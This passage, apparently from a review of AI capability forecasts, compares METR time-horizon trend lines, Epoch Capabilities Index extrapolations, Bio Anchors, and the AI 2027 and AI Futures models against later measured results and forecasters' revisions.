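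Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning. Each new technique gives a burst of growth, and a series of bursts can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. In their fit, basic abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

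This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. METR's published series ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, just before the two forecasts separate.

### How much curvature two years can hide

The ECI trend has continued for longer. Epoch AI's September update fitted its line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records up to June 2026. By 1 September, no model had beaten the last of them, Claude Fable 5. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the index with 166, and the line gives 165.8 for that date. Later scores will be harder to compare with the line because, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index moved to a Bayesian model in November.

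Two years of results were enough to reject steep quadratics and a ceiling just above current performance, but gentler curves are much harder to rule out. Suppose the ECI's growth rate had risen steadily from 12 to 16 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. Halfway through, the curve would be only about one point below a straight line between the same endpoints. The 13 models scatter around their fitted line by about 1.1 points, so nobody could reliably detect the bend. If the acceleration continued, the curve would be about 10 points above the extended straight line by June 2028.

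A slowdown from 16 to 12 points a year would be just as hard to detect and would finish about 10 points below the line. Those two outcomes are 20 points apart, which is well over a year of progress at the current rate. The present data fit both about as well as they fit the straight line.

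## Trend forecasts published in advance, and what happened

METR published its time-horizon forecast in 2025 and has kept measuring new models since. The record covers only about a year and a half, but it is one of the few public tests of a trend line against AI results that came after the forecast was published.

### What METR forecast in 2025

Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025 and later revised it to include o3, which came out that April. They estimated when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Across all frontier models since 2019, the time horizon had doubled every 207 days. Extending that trend gave a date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

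To get the interval, Kwa and colleagues refitted the line thousands of times, randomly varying the tasks, runs, choice of AI models, human times and settings. This method does not account for a change in the growth rate after 2025. They wrote that most of their uncertainty came from such changes and from doubts about how well the tasks represent real work. They expected that training models to act as agents would, if anything, speed up the trend, and that limits on compute growth could slow it.

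They already had signs that growth was speeding up. o3 was so far above the long-run trend line that chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time, and the doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days. If growth continued at its 2024–2025 pace, they put about half the probability of a one-month (167-hour) horizon in 2027 or even late 2026. Reaching that horizon by mid-2027 from o3's 110 minutes requires a doubling time of about four months. They had little confidence in this faster forecast because it relied on only seven frontier models.

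### The measurements

The long-run line, traced back from mid-2029 at 207 days per doubling, is at about 50 minutes in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows two lines starting from that point, one doubling every seven months and the other every four. The numbers in brackets are forecast errors, measured in doublings, and a plus sign means the measured horizon was longer than the forecast.

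| Model | Date | Task set | Measured | Seven-month line | Four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | original | 2.3 hours | 1.4 hours (+0.7) | 2.1 hours (+0.1) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | original | 2.9 hours | 2.0 hours (+0.5) | 3.8 hours (−0.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | original | 4.8 hours | 2.1 hours (+1.2) | 3.9 hours (+0.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | enlarged | 12 hours | 2.6 hours (+2.2) | 6.0 hours (+1.0) |
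| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | new | about 40 hours | 5.6 hours (+2.8) | 21 hours (+0.9) |

The first three rows are the cleanest test, because METR measured those models on the same tasks as the forecast. The seven-month line was too low each time, and the four-month line was never off by more than 0.4 doublings. But the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, which includes both forecasts, so a reader at the end of 2025 could not yet have ruled out the seven-month line.

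In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because people had found some of the old ones confusing or easy to cheat on. METR also moved to different testing software and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 with a horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a modelling mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The trend that doubles every seven months does not reach 12 hours until about May 2027, so the result came about 15 months early. It was also about four months ahead of the trend that doubles every four months. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the four-month forecast of 6 hours, but even its lower end is double the seven-month forecast.

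The new tasks explain little of this miss. They raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon only from 56 to 60 minutes, and starting both lines from 60 minutes instead of 50 would reduce each error by about a quarter of a doubling. Errors in the human times mostly cancel as long as they affect old and new models equally. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise both the starting point and the result.

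An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate, and METR had to estimate the human times for most of its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler also suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which nobody can check without more data from METR. If so, their faster times would make the hard tasks look too short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the measured growth.

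By the spring, the best models were at the top of the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement". The seven-month line predicted only about 4 hours by then, so these results are strong evidence against it, but they can't distinguish the four-month line from a faster one.

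METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the original ones, and models did worse on those that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

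If a work week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra was about 19 months ahead of the seven-month line and a little under four months ahead of the four-month line. The work-week figure is rounded, and a true value of 30 or 50 hours would shift the errors by 0.3 to 0.4 doublings, but the four-month line would still be closer.

METR doesn't measure every release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. The true frontier may at times have been higher than the measured one, in which case both lines were less accurate than they appear.

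The forecast of a one-month horizon has not yet been resolved. One month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach it in spring 2027. That would be more than a year before METR's 80% interval begins, and close to what Kwa and colleagues expected if the 2024–2025 pace continued.

### How far back to fit the line

The two 2025 forecasts both fitted an exponential curve to the same measure, but they included different models. Before publishing, METR found that an exponential matched the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison didn't show whether models from 2019 were still useful for predicting 2026.

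Time Horizon 1.1 gives the doubling time for three fitting windows:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time in the top row didn't change, partly because METR kept the old measurements for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the new tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, so a forecast based on a recent window also depended on which tasks METR had chosen.

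A forecaster in January 2026 could have extended any of these lines. The next table does so for mid-September 2026, when the horizon turned out to be about 40 hours. It uses the doubling times for the enlarged tasks and starts from either of two models that METR had already measured on them:

| Models in the fit | Starting from GPT-5 | Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 15 hours | 15 hours |
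| since 2023 | 30 hours | 25 hours |
| since 2024 | 83 hours | 53 hours |

The forecast varies by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 depending on the window, but by a factor of at most 1.6 depending on the starting model. Forecasts starting from Claude Opus 4.5 were 1.4 doublings too low with the longest window, about 0.7 too low with the middle one, and 0.4 too high with the shortest.

The period of data used to fit the trend also mattered more than the shape of the curve. Moss's linear and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon, apparently 730 hours, 10 months apart. Two plain exponentials fitted to different periods, with doubling times of 196 and 89 days, reach that horizon 25 months apart when extended from Claude Opus 4.5.

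Choosing a recent window is easier with hindsight. Estimates of the long-run doubling time have stayed between 196 and 210 days, but estimates of the recent one have varied widely. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024 models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By January 2026, METR's figure for all models since 2024 was 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the enlarged set. Forecasters had reason to distrust such unstable estimates and prefer the long-run trend, but it predicted much slower progress than occurred.

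Knowing about causes could have helped here. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Kwa and colleagues named agency training as likely to speed up the trend. Either fact was a reason to give models from 2019 less weight, and the forecast would still have been a simple extrapolation with two fitted numbers.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about 5 hours. The long-run trend, a little less than two doublings a year, implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

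Within two months, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, so the forecast allowed for only one more doubling that year. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but the task results behind it were hard to dismiss. Of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. On 5 March, Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

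It isn't yet clear whether the January median of 24 hours or the revised forecast of 100 hours was better. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is already 0.7 doublings above the January median, at the 80th percentile of that forecast, but 1.3 doublings below the revision. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from mid-September, it will be near 80 hours by the end of December, which is closer to the revision. The January median will have been closer if no measured model gets past 49 hours, the midpoint between the two forecasts on a log scale.

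The new tasks also complicate the comparison. Cotra's revised guess was for tasks like those in the old suite, but the November set has more open-ended ones. Models may have shorter horizons on the November set for that reason alone.

Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a useful unit for much longer tasks. Several people can't easily split a one-hour job such as fixing a single bug, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and teams nearly always share the work on a project that takes several person-years. If all long projects were just collections of shorter ones, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage a project of any size by handing out the pieces.

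Cotra thinks splitting long projects into shorter tasks probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project could itself be a two-month task. But to the extent it works, time horizons could go from weeks to years with little further gain in ability. Missing by two doublings at that length would then be a smaller mistake than missing by the two between 1 and 4 hours.

### Forecasts of faster and slower growth

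Some people expected much faster growth than METR's trend line implied. Before the summer of 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get larger training runs to work, and that this might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours that month, 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model measured above 8 hours, about six months later.

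The seven-month trend line was 0.7 doublings too low for GPT-5, which made it more accurate over those months than the argument from causes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because ryan_greenblatt had described 8 hours as a possibility, not as the most likely outcome. Companies did scale up what the argument said they would, but this improved results more slowly than predicted.

Forecasts of accelerating growth could also be too high. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter then used the faster-than-exponential curve on the chart published with AI 2027 to read off a value of 4 hours for the end of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, two doublings below that curve. The chart contained the AI Futures Project's plotting error, so this result is stronger evidence against the chart than against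 accelerating growth in general.

Forecasts of a slowdown have done worse so far. Ge and colleagues' single logistic curve levels off at a horizon of around three and a half hours, about 3.5 doublings below GPT-6 Astra's. Their model with two S-curves levels off only after July 2026, but the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in the November update, which covers that period.

In early 2026, some forecasters made a more specific argument for a slowdown. They said companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but could not keep multiplying it once it took up a large share of their compute. They therefore expected growth to return in 2026 or 2027 to the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months. If growth had returned to that rate straight after Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon would have been about 15 hours by mid-September, 1.4 doublings below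 the actual result. The forecasters could still be right about 2027.

### Lines through the Epoch Capabilities Index

Extrapolations of the ECI did much better than METR's long-run line. The 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues extended are worth about 13 ECI points, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI. Epoch AI's broken line through models up to December 2025 supplies two more rates, one from before April 2024 and one from after. Neither source could have used results from 2026, so each rate gives a forward test. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, they give:

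| Growth rate used | Forecast for June 2026 | Forecast for mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year (before April 2024) | 157 | 159 |
| 13 points a year (whole period) | 161 | 164.5 |
| 15.5 points a year (after April 2024) | 163 | 167 |
| Actual frontier | 162.5 | 166 |

By September, the frontier was about six weeks ahead of the 13-point line and just under a month behind the 15.5-point line. Those two lines are too close to tell which was more accurate, since single models typically scatter by about a point around the trend. The frontier was about ten months ahead of the 8.3-point line.

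Ho and colleagues' forecast came close even though their data included the slower years. Their average of about 13 points a year was nearer to the later rate (15.5) than to the earlier one (8.3). The slow years had much more weight in METR's long-run trend line because it went back to GPT-2 in 2019.

The window for fitting the trend may already be changing again. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's analysis of the AECI, an ECI-style score for Anthropic's models. METR was cautious about the cause of the speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15, close to that of the whole public frontier.

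When dprkay redrew the chart with different sets of models, one sudden jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. That growth would be about 25 points a year rather than 29, so the two readings differ by 4 points after one year and 8 after two. The data include models that Anthropic had not released. The public frontier was still close to the older, slower lines in September, so a forecast of 29 points a year for the whole industry would have been too high. At that rate, the frontier would have gained almost 8 points between June and mid-September, but it gained 3.5.

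A good forecast of the ECI doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts ECI scores to METR-style horizons and puts the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, apparently at 80% success. If 50% horizons are still about five times as long as 80% horizons, this implies a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times the one-work-week figure in METR's November update. Part of the gap may arise because the new suite has more open-ended tasks, which a conversion based on the old tasks would not reflect.

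## Multi-factor models graded against events

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when human-level AI would arrive by modelling what drives AI progress. Its median date was in the 2050s, which now looks far too late to most forecasters. Several of its inputs were close to right, though, so it shows how one bad input can spoil a forecast.

### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

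The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of a human brain.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute grows. This is the yearly growth in spending, times the yearly gain in compute per dollar, times the yearly gain from algorithmic progress.
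3. Find how long that growth takes to close the gap.

If growth is constant, the last step is a division:

years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the gap to AGI was around twelve orders of magnitude.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a report card compiled by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on compute per dollar, and so roughly predicted the boom in data centres. Cotra's report ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. Overall, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later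 estimate is 10.7-fold.

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves growth of about 2.8-fold a year in compute itself, against an observed 3.6-fold. The formula then shows what each error costs over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude:

| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 3.6-fold (observed) | 1.3-fold (assumed) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
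| 2.8-fold (assumed) | 3-fold (observed) | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3.6-fold (observed) | 3-fold (observed) | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten excess years. The top row gives about 2042, still earlier than Cotra's median, presumably because growth slows in the full model.

A model can get most of its parts right and still be wrong overall, because errors in some parts matter more than errors in others. An error in a growth rate compounds every year. After ten years, algorithms that improve by 30% a year are 14 times as efficient, while those that improve by 200% a year are 59,000 times as efficient. An error in the estimate of the compute needed for AGI doesn't compound. If that estimate is off by a factor of ten, the predicted date moves by less than two years at the assumed growth rate, and by about one year at the observed rate.

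This is also why the strangest part of the report, its biological guesses, did little harm to the forecast. One guess was 10^45 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Critics attacked these guesses more than anything else in the report, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

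### Where the 30% came from

Cotra relied mainly on the study that compared the image classifiers EfficientNet-B0 and AlexNet. In that study, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards AGI would be slower than progress on a narrow test that researchers could target directly, and lowered the rate to 30% a year, which doubled the halving time to 32 months.

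Extending the measured trend of 68% a year unchanged would have been only somewhat better, closing the gap in the table in 18 years instead of 22. The larger problem was the choice of trend. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with task difficulty, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, criticised the report for treating such inputs as single values rather than distributions. This made the report overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Distributions would have helped, but they would have needed to be wider than the evidence at the time suggested. The other study that Cotra considered implied halving times between 13 and 36 months. At those rates, the gap would close in 17 to 22 years, which is still longer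 than 12 years.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched component of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist picked up on this warning and argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two poorly known numbers. The main example was Moore's law, which turned out not to matter much, but the second was algorithmic progress.

The "observed" 200% is an estimate, although the regression by Mertens and colleagues, at 0.4 logits a year, also implies roughly threefold growth. The predicted date can't be graded yet because AGI has no agreed arrival date, so the retrospective compares the 2050s with what forecasters believe now. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran that version with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, which is also still in the future.

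### The timeline model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of the next few years in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander also wrote the Bio Anchors retrospective.

Another model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work.

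In the time-horizon method, the median for the first doubling was 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45% weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, then:

time for n doublings = T · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. If the count starts in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, even without any help from AI with the research.

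In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that this end date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that nobody should change the starting horizon by itself. A weaker AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so T would have to rise too. This is a fair defence of the curve, but the date still depends on T and d, and past data provide very little evidence about d.

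titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. This exposed a bug. The code interpolated AI's effect on the speed of research between about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Run backwards, the same interpolation soon falls below 1, as if AI tools had been slowing research down. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later.

Together, the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Eli Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. None of this 27-month shift came from news about AI. A trend line with two fitted parameters leaves far less room for such mistakes.

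Their deeper disagreement was over whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons for the model or a good fit to existing data, and found neither. AI Futures Project replied that people have to act on some view of the future, for example when deciding whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's own median was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

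### The grades for AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to about 75%. The results differed widely between categories:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
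| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | – | mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | – | 17% of the predicted pace |

The score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by about a fifth of the predicted 13 points. The size of the largest training run may be an exception to the result for computing power. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it could not be sure because companies publish so little.

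The 17% is the least informative figure in the table, because nobody can observe the speed-up directly and the lowered starting estimate accounts for most of the shortfall. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Lifland described the figure as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which is a very different result.

The date of grading can matter a lot, as it did for valuation. The February grading put valuation far behind the scenario, but a few months later Lifland considered it about on trend, near the $1 trillion that the scenario gave for April 2026. Valuations rise in steps, when investors put in new money, so a grade given just before a step looks much worse than one given just after.

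The time horizon is the best measure for comparing the multi-factor model with a trend line. Measured time horizons kept pace with a central run of the April 2025 model, so the model clearly did better than METR's trend line, which assumed a seven-month doubling time. But the model's advantage came mostly from starting with a 4.5-month doubling time, and a simple trend line with a four-month doubling time did about as well.

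*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and put the delay at one month. Progress forecast to take five months had taken six, a pace of about 83% of the forecast. At that pace, an event forecast for two years out would come almost five months late.

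The political parts of the scenario have done worse than the technical ones. In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring compute. AI Futures Project concedes that this does not seem to have happened. The scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was nearly right, with a gap of about seven months on the ECI. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical forecasts held up, including those about chatbots, agents and the size of the largest training run of 2024, but that most of its political and cultural ones did not. This matters for any forecast that uses policy or competition as an input.

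A reader at Second Thoughts objected that good early grades provide little evidence for the scenario's main claim. The reader saw AI 2027 as two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap once AI takes over AI research, and argued that being right about the first doesn't make the second more likely. The article under discussion made a related point, that forecasts of explosive progress and of slower progress barely differ until strong AGI arrives. In response to the article, Lifland said that evidence favouring one view or the other should appear earlier, though interpreting it will take care. The most relevant evidence would be the speed-up of AI research, the category with the worst grade and the weakest data.

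### One number that moves the date from 2028 to 2049

In December 2025, the group replaced its model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The new milestone was the Automated Coder, which a company has when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

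Most of the 33 parameters matter much less than d, the ratio between one doubling time and the next. METR points out that changing d alone can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The formula for n doublings explains how. Suppose the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and has to reach one working year, which is twelve doublings, and the first takes 5.5 months, the group's median in December 2025:

| d | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for twelve doublings |
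|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% shorter | 2.6 years |
| 0.92 | 8% shorter | 3.6 years |
| 1 | the same | 5.5 years |
| 1.08 | 8% longer | 8.7 years |

In the actual model, d applies to the effective compute each doubling takes, not the number of months. Compute growth is likely to slow around 2030, so the later dates are spread much further apart than in the table.

METR's data can't determine the value of d, because Moss's linear and quadratic curves, which correspond to constant and shrinking doubling times, fitted it about equally well. The forecasters therefore used judgement. Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for d. Comparing the jump from 1 to 4 hours with the jump from 1 to 4 weeks implied a d of about 0.93, and comparing the jump from 1 to 4 weeks with the jump from 1 to 4 years implied about 0.7. Lifland chose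 0.92 for the model because 0.7 fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

Adding 30 other inputs doesn't reduce this uncertainty. In terms of the condition for including a variable, the most important effect has a very large standard error.

### METR's eight-parameter version

Thomas Kwa of METR built a smaller model in February 2026, partly to remove d. It leaves out the time horizon and calculates f, the share of AI research that AI can do, directly from effective compute. The parameter v sets how quickly extra capability turns into automation. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032.

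A trend line through f gives almost the same answer as the full model. The middle of METR's range for f in January 2026 is about 38%, so f must rise by 5.1 logits to reach 99%. With v at the middle of its range and effective compute still growing 13-fold a year, that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The full model also includes feedback, which speeds up progress, and slower growth in researchers and compute after 2029, which delays it. These effects nearly cancel, so the full model's date is only about a year later than the trend line's.

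The date depends much more on v. The same straight line reaches 99% at the start of 2029 at one end of METR's range for v and in spring 2034 at the other. The other influential parameter is β, which sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The remaining parameters have modest effects. Even the relative importance of researchers and compute hardly matters, because both grow quickly.

There was almost no automation before 2025 for METR to backtest the model on, but the model's forecasts can be tested against later results. In the model, AI speeds up research by a factor of (1 / (1 − f))^α, where f is the share of research that is automated and α sets how much extra research labour helps. With every assumption in the middle of its range, f rises to about 56% by November 2026 and research runs about 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. With f, v and α all at their fastest settings,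 f reaches 81% and research runs 1.8 times as fast.

That November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. If that is right, Anthropic was near the limit of what Kwa's model allows only nine months after the model was published. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, so an error in this direction is not surprising, but its size is. One company's internal progress is also an imperfect test of a model meant for the whole frontier.

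### A year of revisions

The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model have revised their dates about once a quarter. The first three rows give medians for the Automated Coder. The last row is for a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
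|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | new ways of setting the model |
| November 2026 | 2027 (harder milestone) | 2027 (harder milestone) | METR's findings on Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In the formula for n doublings, with d at 0.92 and a starting horizon of 30 minutes, the first change brings the date forward by about a year and the second by about three months. Most of the revision therefore came from the doubling time, which any trend extrapolation also uses.

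The 5.5-month doubling time was too long. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.8 hours, it implied a horizon of about 16 hours in mid-September 2026, but the result was about 40. From the same start, the trend across METR's models since 2023 gave 25 hours, and the trend since 2024 gave 53. The multi-factor model's doubling time came from the same data as those trends, but its forecasters chose a more cautious value than either.

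By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had two alternatives to extrapolating the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, which can be done by hand. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2-fold, the doubling time of the speed-up minus one at 5 months, and the speed-up that would mark an Automated Coder at 20-fold. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

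This simple extrapolation from three numbers became the group's preferred way of setting the larger model. Its weak point is the estimate of the current speed-up. METR's study of programmers gave 1.04- to 1.2-fold, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4-fold in a survey. Raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4 moves the predicted date from May 2029 to September 2027.

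All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods assume the same growth in effective compute and the same person chose the settings for each. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They changed their dates again three months later.

A good forecast can still need a large revision. The direction of the revision shouldn't be predictable, though, because a forecaster who knew that the next one would be towards earlier dates ought to make it now. Probability theory also limits how often large revisions should happen. If a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance, the chance of later raising this to 50% or more should be at most 30%, because the later probabilities have to average 15%. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10%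 chance by June 2027. In November, he thought the harder milestone likely to arrive in 2027. One jump like that is compatible with good forecasting, but several in a row would not be.

The direction of the revisions isn't strong evidence against the forecasts either. Three revisions in one year all moved the dates earlier, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three would all go the same way a quarter of the time. During 2025, the same people had mostly moved their dates later. Trend forecasts have been just as unstable. METR's estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 143 days to 89 in less than a year, and Cotra gave up a forecast of the time horizon within two months.

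The most serious evidence against the model is a result outside its stated range. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and don't yet have a firm explanation. They estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although it was the category furthest behind in February.

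Their new dates come partly from simple extrapolations and partly from filtering the old model. They run the model many times with different random settings and keep only the runs in which AI causes a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 |
| Line through AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
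| Share of Anthropic's research tasks automated, extended | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of the speed-up, extended | mid-2028 |

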